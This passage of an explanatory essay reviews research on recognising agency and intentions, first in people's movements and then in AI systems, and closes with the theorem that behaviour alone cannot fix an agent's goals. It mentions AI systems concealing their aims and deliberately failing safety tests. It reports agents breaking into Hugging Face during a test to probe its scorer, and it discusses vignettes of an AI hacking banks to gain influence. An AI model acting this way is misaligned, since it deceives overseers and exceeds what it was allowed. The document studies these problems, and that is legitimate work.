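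The most famous demonstration of this kind has no suitable record for checking viewers' judgments. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of triangles and a circle moving about. Viewers reported strong impressions of goals, such as one triangle trying to catch another. Barrett and colleagues review later studies that used simple moving shapes to elicit similar judgments from people in several cultures, infants as young as nine months, and chimpanzees.

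That is evidence of wide agreement, but to measure accuracy we would have to decide what the right answer was. If it is what the triangles wanted, everyone who saw a pursuit made a false alarm, because the triangles did not want anything. If it is the story the film-makers meant to tell, the viewers may well have been right, but they recognised Heider and Simmel's intention rather than a goal the triangles had, in the way that a reader recognises what a novelist means a character to be doing.

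The arrowheads in Berlin looked much the same on the screen, but a person with an assigned task steered each one, so there was a correct answer about which one was chasing.

### Reading a grasp

An intention should be harder to infer from a single movement than from a long interaction. Many researchers have assumed that a single movement is usually not enough, because the same movement fits many intentions. *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016) quotes two examples: someone who raises a hand in the street could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, and a man in a white coat who holds a scalpel to another person's chest could be a surgeon or a murderer. Anscombe's murderer and indifferent workman at the pump pose the same difficulty.

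Nobody can tell two identical movements apart by watching, but people often move a little differently when they have different aims. *The visible face of intention* describes an early experiment in which people grasped a disk either to throw it or to fit it carefully into place. Their hands took longer to slow down when they were going to fit it.

Cavallo and colleagues asked 17 people to reach for a bottle, to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Cameras tracked markers on their hands. A statistical classifier used 16 measurements of each reach, such as the height of the wrist, and identified the intention correctly in 92.3% of cases. The movements therefore contained plenty of information about what the person would do next.

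Human observers could use very little of the information in a reach about whether the person meant to drink or pour. They watched videos that stopped as the fingers touched the bottle. In the first experiment, they saw the 100 reaches most typical of drinking or pouring and scored 0.608. This score is the probability that an observer leans more towards "pour" on a randomly chosen pouring clip than on a randomly chosen drinking clip, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the second experiment, new observers saw all 256 reaches in the same half of the collection, typical or not. They were right 51.9% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

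For the third experiment, the researchers used a model of the earlier observers' choices to select, from the other half of the reaches, the 100 that people should find easiest. Accuracy rose to 67.7%. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports a similar experiment, in which observers correctly identified 74% of drinking grasps and 73% of pouring grasps.

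Cavallo and colleagues conclude that observers use information about intention in movement, and the results from their selected clips support this. But the 51.9% figure is at least as important for the argument from recognition, because nobody selects the clearest movements for us in everyday life.

In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) tried to get closer to everyday conditions. They filmed four people, as if from across a dinner table, picking up a cup either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else. The actors moved at their own pace and wore hats to hide their eyes. Observers saw each of 64 clips once, up to the moment before the cup left the table.

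In the first experiment, the median score of 30 observers was 50.8%. A standard test put the group just above chance, but a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that they did better than chance. In a later, larger experiment, which was preregistered and run online, the 49 observers included in the analysis averaged 46.9%.

That score is about three standard errors below 50%, which is unlikely if people were guessing. The planned test was designed only to detect better-than-chance performance, so this result can't be treated as a finding. The observers may have shared a mistaken idea of what a drinking grasp looks like, which happened to mislead them on these 64 clips. If so, they were detecting real differences between the movements but drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

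Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements, so they could not tell whether the movements contained too few cues to the actors' intentions or the observers missed the cues. They also note that the online observers may have been less motivated, though 80% answered every trial in time and only one missed more than two. Even so, their results agree with the 51.9% from unselected grasps of a bottle. People usually can't tell what someone will do with an object just from how the hand reaches for it.

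### Seeing intentions in accidents

Besides choosing the wrong intention, people can see an intention in something that nobody meant to do. Evelyn Rosset (2008) gave people sentences about actions and asked whether each action was done on purpose or by accident. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Rosset's experiments answered "on purpose" more often when they had to decide quickly. Rosset proposed that we interpret actions as intentional by default and need extra time and effort to recognise an accident.

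Moore and Pope (2014) looked for the same bias in people watching a movement. Participants saw a hand with one finger strapped to a key, which then went down. They were told that either the person had pressed the key or a hidden pulley had moved the finger. The pulley had moved it every time, but participants more often called the movement intentional. The result is less striking than it sounds, because the clip gave them few clues and people normally press keys on purpose. The study also used only one clip of one person, with 24 trials.

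Tidoni and colleagues repeated the experiment with two people, four clips and more trials. They told participants that a device sometimes pulled the finger down, but the device was fake and an experimenter moved the button by hand. The finger's posture strongly affected participants' judgements. In the first half of the session, they judged 72% of movements with a bent finger intentional, but only 25% of those with a straight finger. In the second half, the figures were 63% and 29%. The four figures average 47%, so participants had no general preference for "intentional".

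Response times did not fit Rosset's account either. If "intentional" were the default, people should give that answer faster whichever posture they saw. They were faster to say "intentional" for the bent finger (0.62 seconds, against 0.70 for "unintentional"), but faster to say "unintentional" for the straight finger (0.59 seconds, against 0.72 for "intentional"). Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people compare the posture with the goal and call the movement intentional if the two fit, as a bent finger fits pressing a button. The timing evidence is limited because the clock started only when the question appeared, about a third of a second after the finger had stopped. Participants could already have decided by then.

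The percentages can't be read as accuracy scores, because the people in the clips timed their own movements to match the experimenter's, which leaves no clear record of which movements they intended. The experiment can still test whether viewers have a fixed tendency to say "intentional", and it found none.

Moore and Pope found a stronger bias towards seeing intention in people with more schizotypal traits, such as a tendency to find meaning in random events. But in the 2025 study, people who reported more unusual perceptual experiences judged the straight finger intentional more often and the bent finger less often. Overall, they were no more inclined than others to see intention.

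Playing a video in slow motion can also make an action look more intentional. Caruso and colleagues (2016) attributed this to viewers feeling that the person had more time to act. Slowing down a recording does not make the action more deliberate, so if the speed changes viewers' answers, some of those answers must be wrong, whatever the person intended. More time does not always have this effect, though. Tidoni and colleagues varied how long the hand lay still before the finger moved. Participants judged the bent finger's movement intentional 72% of the time after a wait of 0.4 seconds, but 60% after 1.6 seconds. The delay made no difference for the straight finger.

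### Whether people are tuned to over-detect agency

One theory is that evolution made people too ready to detect agents because missing one could be far more costly than imagining one. Suppose that a rustle in the grass might be a predator. Running away costs 1 unit of effort, while staying when there is a predator costs 100. If p is the probability of a predator, running is worthwhile whenever

100p > 1

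or whenever the probability is above 1%. Someone who follows this rule may run from the wind dozens of times for every real predator and still be acting sensibly. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning error management. Scholars of religion, among them Stewart Guthrie, have used the idea of over-detection to explain why people believe in gods and spirits.

The calculation supports running, but not believing that a predator is there. A person could think "probably the wind" and run anyway. To explain false beliefs, the theory needs the further assumption that evolution made us cautious by changing what we perceive or believe, rather than only how we respond.

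Barrett and colleagues saw some support for error management in their results. Being chased is dangerous, so people should be quick to see chasing, and the German adults wrongly answered "chasing" on 7% of the clips that showed something else. Only "playing" had a higher rate, at 10%. Error management doesn't explain that higher rate, because playing is harmless. The researchers suggest that the adults answered "playing" too often because play includes movements from all the other categories.

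The results for the dots fit the theory less well. Someone with a low threshold for seeing a chase should rarely miss one, but German adults missed 27% of chases, a higher rate than for any other interaction. Fighting is also dangerous, yet the Shuar adults' false alarm rate was lowest for fighting (12%). The children had the fewest false alarms for chasing, though this may be because some avoided a word they did not know.

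A more basic limitation is that every clip in these experiments showed the movements of agents, so the experiments can't test the prediction that people will see agents where there are none. The widespread belief that spirits cause storms doesn't test it either, since people can hold that belief without ever having misperceived a movement. The argument that missing an agent is worse than a false alarm is plausible, but none of this evidence shows that people have a general tendency to over-detect agency. There is better evidence that particular conditions, such as judging in haste or watching in slow motion, make people more likely to see intention.

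### When most detections are wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that animals cause 5% of the rustles in a wood and the wind causes the rest. A walker detects an animal in 95% of the rustles that animals cause, but also in 20% of those caused by the wind. Out of 2,000 rustles:

| | Walker detects an animal | Walker does not | Total |
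|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wind | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| Total | 475 | 1,525 | 2,000 |

The walker detects an animal 475 times, but an animal is present in only 95 of those cases, or 20%, even though the walker misses just one animal in twenty. When the walker decides that there is no animal, the walker is right in 1,520 of 1,525 cases, or 99.7%.

We also can't summarise the walker's ability with a single accuracy figure. The walker is right about 1,615 of the 2,000 rustles, or 81%. Someone who ignored the sounds and always said "wind" would be right 95% of the time but would never find an animal.

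Now suppose the same person judges whether people's movements are intentional, with the same rates of hits and false alarms. Of 2,000 movements, 95%, or 1,900, are intentional, and the observer recognises 1,805 of them. The observer also calls 20 of the 100 unintentional movements intentional. A judgment of "intentional" is now right in 1,805 cases out of 1,825, or about 99%. A readiness to see intention would cause constant mistakes about noises in a wood, but it causes few when we watch other people, because most of their movements are intentional.

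Laboratory results can mislead when a category is more common in the experiment than in everyday life. In the grasping experiments, each intention appeared in half the clips, and in the main arrowhead experiment, each interaction appeared in a sixth of them. If real chases are much rarer than one interaction in six, an observer who is equally good at telling the categories apart will be wrong more often when they say "chasing".

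### Which judgments are reliable

The scores in these experiments are hard to compare directly because a guess is right more often with two options than with six. A rough correction is to suppose that an observer recognises the intention in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest. If c is the proportion of correct answers and g is the chance that a guess is right, then

c = k + (1 − k)g

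and so k = (c − g)/(1 − g). For the arrowheads, this gives (0.75 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.167), or 0.70. Real observers often have a partial impression, so k does not literally count the moments of recognition, but it does put the experiments on one scale.

| Task | Options | Correct | Corrected for guessing (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads, clearest clips (Barrett and colleagues) | 6 | 75% | 0.70 |
| Arrowheads, earlier version without payments | 6 | 49% | 0.39 |
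| Dots, German adults | 2 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Dots, Shuar adults | 2 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Dots, German four-year-olds | 2 | 64% | 0.28 |
| Programmed agents (IGERT) | 4 | 52% | 0.36 |
| Bottle grasps, selected as easy (Cavallo and colleagues) | 2 | 67.7% | 0.35 |
| Bottle grasps, unselected | 2 | 51.9% | 0.04 |
| Cup grasps, online (Rutkowska and colleagues) | 2 | 46.9% | below 0 |

People recognise intentions fairly accurately when they watch two agents interact for twenty seconds or more and know the few things the agents might be doing. They are most accurate when the agents want to be understood. They learn little or nothing about intention from one short reach for a cup or a bottle, unless an experimenter has chosen reaches that are unusually easy to interpret.

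Intentions are hard to recognise from grasps partly because people grasp the same object for the same purpose in different ways. *Doing It Your Way* identified three styles of grasping a bottle to pour from it, three of grasping it to drink and two of grasping it to put it in a box. An observer who has learned to recognise one style of grasping to pour may therefore misread another. Observers also find it easier to recognise the intentions of people who move as they do, according to *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding*.

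Outside the laboratory, we rarely have to rely on movement alone. Cavallo and colleagues point out that an empty glass near the bottle suggests that someone is about to pour. We may also know that the person is thirsty, or hear them offer somebody a drink. The experiments deliberately remove such clues, so they probably underestimate how well people do in familiar surroundings. This supports the argument from recognition only up to a point, because if people succeed by knowing about glasses and thirst, their success does not show that an intention can be recovered from behaviour alone.

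There is less evidence on the simpler judgment that something is an agent at all. *Humans are Well Tuned to Detecting Agents Among Non-agents* (Wykowska, Kajopoulos et al., 2015) reports two experiments on whether people can detect human agents from subtle behavioural cues, but most of the studies above took agency for granted. People can clearly tell an ant from a rock, but they already know what ants and rocks are, so this is little evidence of how well they recognise agency in unfamiliar cases.

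These experiments also did not test whether observers can recognise an aim that an agent is hiding, which was the case that first motivated Gietelink Oldenziel. The Berlin players could instead earn a Deutschmark by making the chase easy to recognise. Observers could often tell that one arrowhead was chasing the other, and the experimenters' record confirmed this, but they could not have seen on the screen that the players were also trying to earn the money.

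## Recognising agency in AI systems

Most of the agents in the experiments so far were people, even when they appeared on the screen as arrowheads. Gietelink Oldenziel's post opens with a different case, an AI system with strong reason to hide its goals. People's success with other people and with ants is relevant to that case only if the ability extends to artificial agents. It seems to extend a little. Observers correctly named the current state of simple programmed agents about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but those agents had only four possible states and could not mislead anyone.

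### Familiar cues with different causes

A cue is evidence of an aim only if it would be less likely without the aim. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a clerk writes, "I'm looking into this for you." Suppose also that clerks who are trying to arrange a refund write this 90% of the time, and clerks who are not trying write it 10% of the time. The customer should then multiply the odds that the clerk is trying by nine:

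new odds = old odds × P(reply | trying) / P(reply | not trying)

A chatbot might produce the same sentence 90% of the time whether or not it is doing anything about the refund, because similar requests usually got similar replies in its training text. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reply is no evidence that the chatbot is doing anything about the refund. These numbers are invented, but we can't learn the real ones for chatbots from experience with clerks.

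Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that we readily take fluent text as a sign of a mind because language normally comes from people and expresses their beliefs and intentions. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and suggest that knowing we are talking to a computer may not stop it. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with more understanding than its mechanism justified.

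One reply, which Freire and colleagues attribute to Cappelen and Dever, is that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with modern language models. Freire and colleagues answer that a system's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and that even consistent performance doesn't show that users are right about what produces it. Both sides have a point. Staying on course through a long and varied exchange is harder to do by rote than producing one sentence, so it should be stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on how well a system without the relevant aims could do it, and we can't learn that from the conversation. Freire and colleagues also accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be correct.

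*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) cites researchers who warn against treating a language model's behaviour as evidence of true intentions, because developers train these models to imitate human language. Purposeful-looking text is therefore weaker evidence of goals when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. The model could still have goals, since it might imitate goal-directed people partly by acquiring goals of its own.

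Intentions are even harder to recognise when a system conceals them. The Berlin players earned money when a judge could tell what they were doing. Developers who train a system on people's approval reward it for seeming helpful, whether it is helpful or is using that appearance to serve another aim. Human observers learn to read intentions mostly from people who aren't trying to mislead them, so their accuracy in those cases is weak evidence of how well they would read such a system.

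### What people attribute to AI systems

Many recent studies examine what people believe about AI systems. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had various mental capacities, including the ability to have intentions. A second study with 604 people replicated the result.

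*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 2,702 participants, that described a single AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Calling the AI sentient made people think it more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of calling it autonomous on how sentient people thought it was. Participants apparently inferred that an AI able to feel also governed itself, although a system could have either capacity without the other.

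In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge an AI's part in causing harm. They recruited 689 British and American adults online for five studies. Each participant read a story in which money was lost after a person and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the outcome, how well it could foresee it and how much blame it deserved. They also estimated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

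In the first study, 50 people read that a user had told the AI to make money and that the AI had decided on its own to do so by hacking. They rated the AI above the user on causality (80 versus 42), blame (78 versus 45) and foreseeability (68 versus 38). They put the likelihood of the losses at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm.

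The second study varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the means. In one version the user ordered the hacking. In another, the AI decided that money would increase its influence over society and hacked the banks without being asked to make any. (The paper reports 159 recruits, though its three groups add up to 162.) Each cell gives the mean rating for the AI, then for the user:

| Who chose what | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability |
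|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

The AI's ratings rose sharply when it chose the means, but they were no higher when it also had an ambition of its own. An AI that wanted power scored almost the same as one that was carrying out an errand. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for the party that acted knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint. On that reading, the ratings depended more on whether people saw the hacking as the AI's own doing than on what further aim they saw in it.

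Participants also judged a human more harshly for the same choice. In the third study, the AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks. Participants rated that person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same choice in the second study. In the fourth study, a developer who had skipped the security tests received causality ratings similar to the AI's. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

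The fifth study used the original story but divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, even though the user gave the same harmless instruction.

Blame does not always imply that people see an intention, so a blame rating is a poor substitute for asking people what they think a system was trying to do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide legal fault for accidental harms involving AI, and 36% assigned some of it to the AI system. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again. The AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

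### Why these studies do not measure accuracy

All of these studies measure attribution rather than accuracy, because there is no agreed record of what an AI system intends, or even of which systems are agents. Carro and Lagnado's AI exists only in a story, and they acknowledge that its intention could be ambiguous because, for example, it might be aware that somebody was testing its capabilities.

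The goals of real AI systems are also hard to establish. A vending machine's design is the obvious evidence of its goals, but the developers of a language model choose a training procedure and don't write goals into the model directly. Whether the trained model has the goals they hoped for is usually the question in dispute. The model's own statements are doubtful evidence too, because training also shaped them.

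Experts also disagree about the broader category of AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition. It quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools. A program that ran a fixed sequence of steps overnight might be an agent under OpenAI's description but not under Anthropic's, so whether an observer would be right to call it an agent depends on the definition used.

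Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think the search for such a record is misguided. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, rather than a property a system has in some measurable amount, and that this status can vary with the observer and the social setting. They cite a study in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. They also warn that talk of increasingly agentic AI can help companies shift blame onto their products.

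If they are right, observers can agree or disagree about an AI's agency but cannot be correct or mistaken about it, and the first step of the argument from recognition has no clear meaning for AI systems. Their view fits accountability well, because people decide whom to hold responsible. It fits less well with questions such as whether a delivery robot would take the ramp if it learned that the lift would fail, because the answer does not depend on what status anyone gives the robot. If an account of agency is built on such counterfactuals, observers can be mistaken, although people still have to choose that account.

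We can sometimes detect inaccuracy without a record, as with slow-motion video. Chen and colleagues' videos changed people's beliefs about language models without changing the models, so if there is a correct answer, the groups can't all have been right. The same reasoning applies to the user whose causality rating halved when the story split the AI in two.

### A language model in a grid world

Researchers who want better evidence than impressions can measure how directly a system pursues a goal it has been given. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a marked square on a grid, moving one step at a time with the whole grid in view. The researchers computed the shortest routes and checked whether each move lay on one. They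 ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

The system's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no wrong moves on open floors but got only 67% right in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and goal squares, made no statistically significant difference. We would expect this from a system that is heading for the goal square but navigates some grids less well than others.

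Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could call this a second, weaker goal or a bad habit, and counting the moves would not show which description is correct.

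They give several reasons why behaviour alone is not enough. A system may pursue a goal but lack the ability to reach it, so that its repeated failure looks like indifference. It may act sensibly on a false belief about its surroundings, like the robot that took the ramp because it wrongly believed the lift was out of order. A system with aims that its developers would reject may behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those aims.

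Probes were trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to find out how it represented the grid. Each probe was a small classifier that predicted from these numbers what each square contained. The better of two types of probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal only approximately, though on average within two steps even on the largest grids, and it often missed walls.

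The researchers then checked the model's moves against the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure is hard to interpret by itself, because on a grid with few walls two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would count as right even on a map with the goal in an arbitrary place.

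The model's moves give another reason for caution. If the model acted on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the real grid does, but 82.5% of them were optimal on the map and about 87% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they had reduced an imprecise representation to a single best guess for each position. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. Some of that gain may be automatic, however, since more candidates can make more moves count as optimal.

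They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the grid but before it moved, a probe predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. At best, a probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7% of the time, using activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, but routes across a grid often repeat the same move, so a guesser that took this into account would do better.

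A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, just as Cheryl's bananas carried information about her migraines without causing them. To test whether the model uses the information, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing activations in one layer at the positions the probes had read from had no effect. They conclude that the causal link between these representations and behaviour has yet to be established.

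*Goal Encoding in LLMs* reports more direct causal evidence from coding tasks. It identifies attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and finds that the output of some encodes the next sub-goal, such as one stage of a sorting program. That encoding could make the model carry out the same sub-goal in a different programming language, which requires different text. The paper also uses the heads to obtain verbal descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions. Such a method might eventually reveal an aim that behaviour conceals. Researchers can check it on coding tasks because they know the sub-goals, but they would have no such check on an aim that nobody had suspected.

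### Aims in an agent's own words

Investigators can also read what an agent writes while it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing answers. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons), and over 70,000 messages and files, largely using AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

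Someone who saw only the break-in could easily have guessed that the agents wanted the answers. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of their motive than the break-in alone, but it is still a kind of testimony, so Anscombe's doubt about people's statements of their own intentions applies to it too.

### Predictions about new situations

Evidence from one setting may also fail to carry over to another. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) applied Dennett's account to AI and proposed that, instead of debating whether systems will "be agents", we ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one, given the information we have. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is not enough for arguments about AI risk. People who make those arguments predict that a system will do something after deployment that it never did under observation,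 and they usually support the prediction by calling the system an agent with the wrong goal. But if calling it an agent means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts it, we still need a reason to expect the stance to keep working. None of the situations observed so far involved human extinction, so successful predictions in them do not justify a prediction about one that does. Shah thought the argument needs something else, such as details of how the system works inside, trends across many systems, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

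jbkjr replied that reliable prediction need not mean prediction in familiar situations only. We could require that a model of the system's beliefs and desires also work in unfamiliar ones. To build such a model, we would want it to mirror the real causes of the behaviour, and so would need assumptions about the system's architecture and training. In jbkjr's view these assumptions supplement the intentional stance without replacing it: the stance explains what we mean by an agent, and the assumptions explain why a description in terms of goals should still hold when circumstances change.

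The reply saves the definition, but Shah's main point still holds, because a record of successful predictions cannot by itself show that a system meets the stricter requirement. We seldom notice this limitation with people. We may never have seen a colleague in a fire, but we know how other people behave in fires, and she is built much like them. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no comparable group, and a system that resembles people in conversation may not resemble them in an emergency.

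## Why behaviour alone does not fix an agent's goals

The argument from recognition assumes that no impossibility result rules out what people do when they discern agency. gworley had suggested that such a result might, pointing to work on inferring preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that even an observer who knows everything an agent would do cannot work out what it wants without assuming something about how it makes decisions. They also argue that favouring simple explanations can't replace such assumptions.

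### Policies, planners and reward functions

A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state it could be in. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner turns reward functions into policies, and includes all of the agent's good sense, biases and mistakes. If the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π, then

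p(R) = π

and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour.

In a simplified example, a delivery robot can take the lift or the ramp, and the lift is either working or broken. The robot takes the lift when it works and the ramp when it doesn't. The natural explanation is that the robot wants to deliver its parcel and chooses sensibly. In formal terms, its reward could be the chance of delivery (0.9 for a working lift, 0 for a broken one and 0.6 for the ramp), and its planner could pick the action with the higher reward.

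Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. Watching for longer is then useless, because the observer can already predict everything that would happen. The Intentional Agency Experiment would not help either. In this small world, telling the robot that the lift would fail is the same as putting it in the state where the lift is broken, and we already know it then takes the ramp.

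The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function is. The robot could therefore want the parcel delivered, want it lost or want nothing, and still behave exactly the same way.

Assuming that the agent is rational doesn't solve the problem. This robot has four possible policies, and each is the best one for some reward function. If we assume only that the robot picks the action with the highest reward, nothing it does could prove us wrong.

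### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong describe three degenerate explanations, which fit any policy and tell us nothing about it. For our robot, they use these rewards:

| State and action | Indifferent | Greedy | Self-defeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift working, takes lift | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Lift working, takes ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift broken, takes lift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
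| Lift broken, takes ramp | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The indifferent robot has no goals, and its planner is a fixed routine that takes the lift if it is working and the ramp if the lift is broken. The greedy robot always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever action it actually takes and 0 to every other action. The self-defeating robot has the opposite rewards and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

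The robot would behave the same way if it wanted to keep the parcel downstairs but always picked the action least likely to keep it there. Anyone who wants to help the robot needs to know which goal it has, because repairing the lift helps if it wants to deliver the parcel but makes things worse for it if it wants the parcel to stay downstairs.

The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that if a helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

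### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists often prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it.

The simplest explanation is the shortest program that specifies a compatible planner and reward function. We can turn it into the indifferent explanation by adding instructions that run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, define a new planner that always produces this policy, and set all rewards to 0. The indifferent explanation is therefore longer than the simplest one by at most the length of these instructions. Similar additions give the greedy and self-defeating explanations. To reverse a sensible explanation, we only need to put a minus sign in front of the reward function and make the planner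 reverse it back.

The proofs of these results depend on the choice of programming language. A contrived language could use the single symbol "0" for the explanation we favour and make all the others extremely long. The proofs therefore assume a "reasonable" language in which the added instructions are short. Defining which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

The proofs show that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any other, and that a sensible explanation and its mirror image are about equally complex, but they don't establish which of those two is shorter. Even a small difference in length can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. If the mirror image took ten more bits, it would start out about a thousand times less probable.

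Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that any explanation of human behaviour that people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They need this further claim to conclude that simplicity actually favours the degenerate explanations. One of their arguments is that separating people's preferences from their mistakes takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify how much of each offer reflects what the person wants and how much reflects the bias, but the person's behaviour consists only of the offers.

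They also point out that people disagree about what is reasonable. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

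Disagreement over how to explain somebody's behaviour adds little complexity. If a short program could list a million reasonable explanations, picking one would take only about 20 more bits. The conjecture therefore depends mainly on how long a program must be to specify what makes an explanation reasonable. The best evidence that it must be long is that nobody has found a short one, which is suggestive but not proof.

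### Which goal, or whether there is one

The theorem supports gworley's objection to the first round of the test. To conclude that an agent lacks a goal because it didn't choose the best action for that goal, we have to assume a particular planner, and no amount of behaviour could confirm that assumption.

Gietelink Oldenziel replied that humans can discern agency, but the theorem assumes that a system has a planner and a reward function, and concerns only which reward function it has. People's ability to tell an ant from a rock is therefore consistent with the theorem. The theorem is a good objection to the test's verdicts about goals, but it isn't the general impossibility theorem about agency that Gietelink Oldenziel thought unlikely.

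A similar argument applies to agency, though Mindermann and Armstrong do not make it. The indifferent explanation, in which something has no goals and simply follows a routine, fits the behaviour of an ant as well as that of a rock. If an agent must have a goal, behaviour without further assumptions can't show that anything is an agent. People can still recognise agency by bringing assumptions to the task, as they do when they recognise goals.

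### What people must be assuming

The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

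We rarely notice that we make such assumptions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong imagines that Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Watching how she responds when he flirts, what she confesses to her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards would help us find out which, but only if Alice works as other people do. An agent could want Bob but act in every situation exactly like a person who wants money, though such an agent doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

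This explanation of people's success supports the second step of the argument from recognition, because the theorem rules out only methods that use behaviour without normative assumptions, and people don't use such a method. The explanation also casts doubt on the third step, the claim that something simpler can approximate what people do. People may succeed because they share a large body of assumptions specifically about human beings, and a model may need so many of these assumptions to work that it would no longer be simple.

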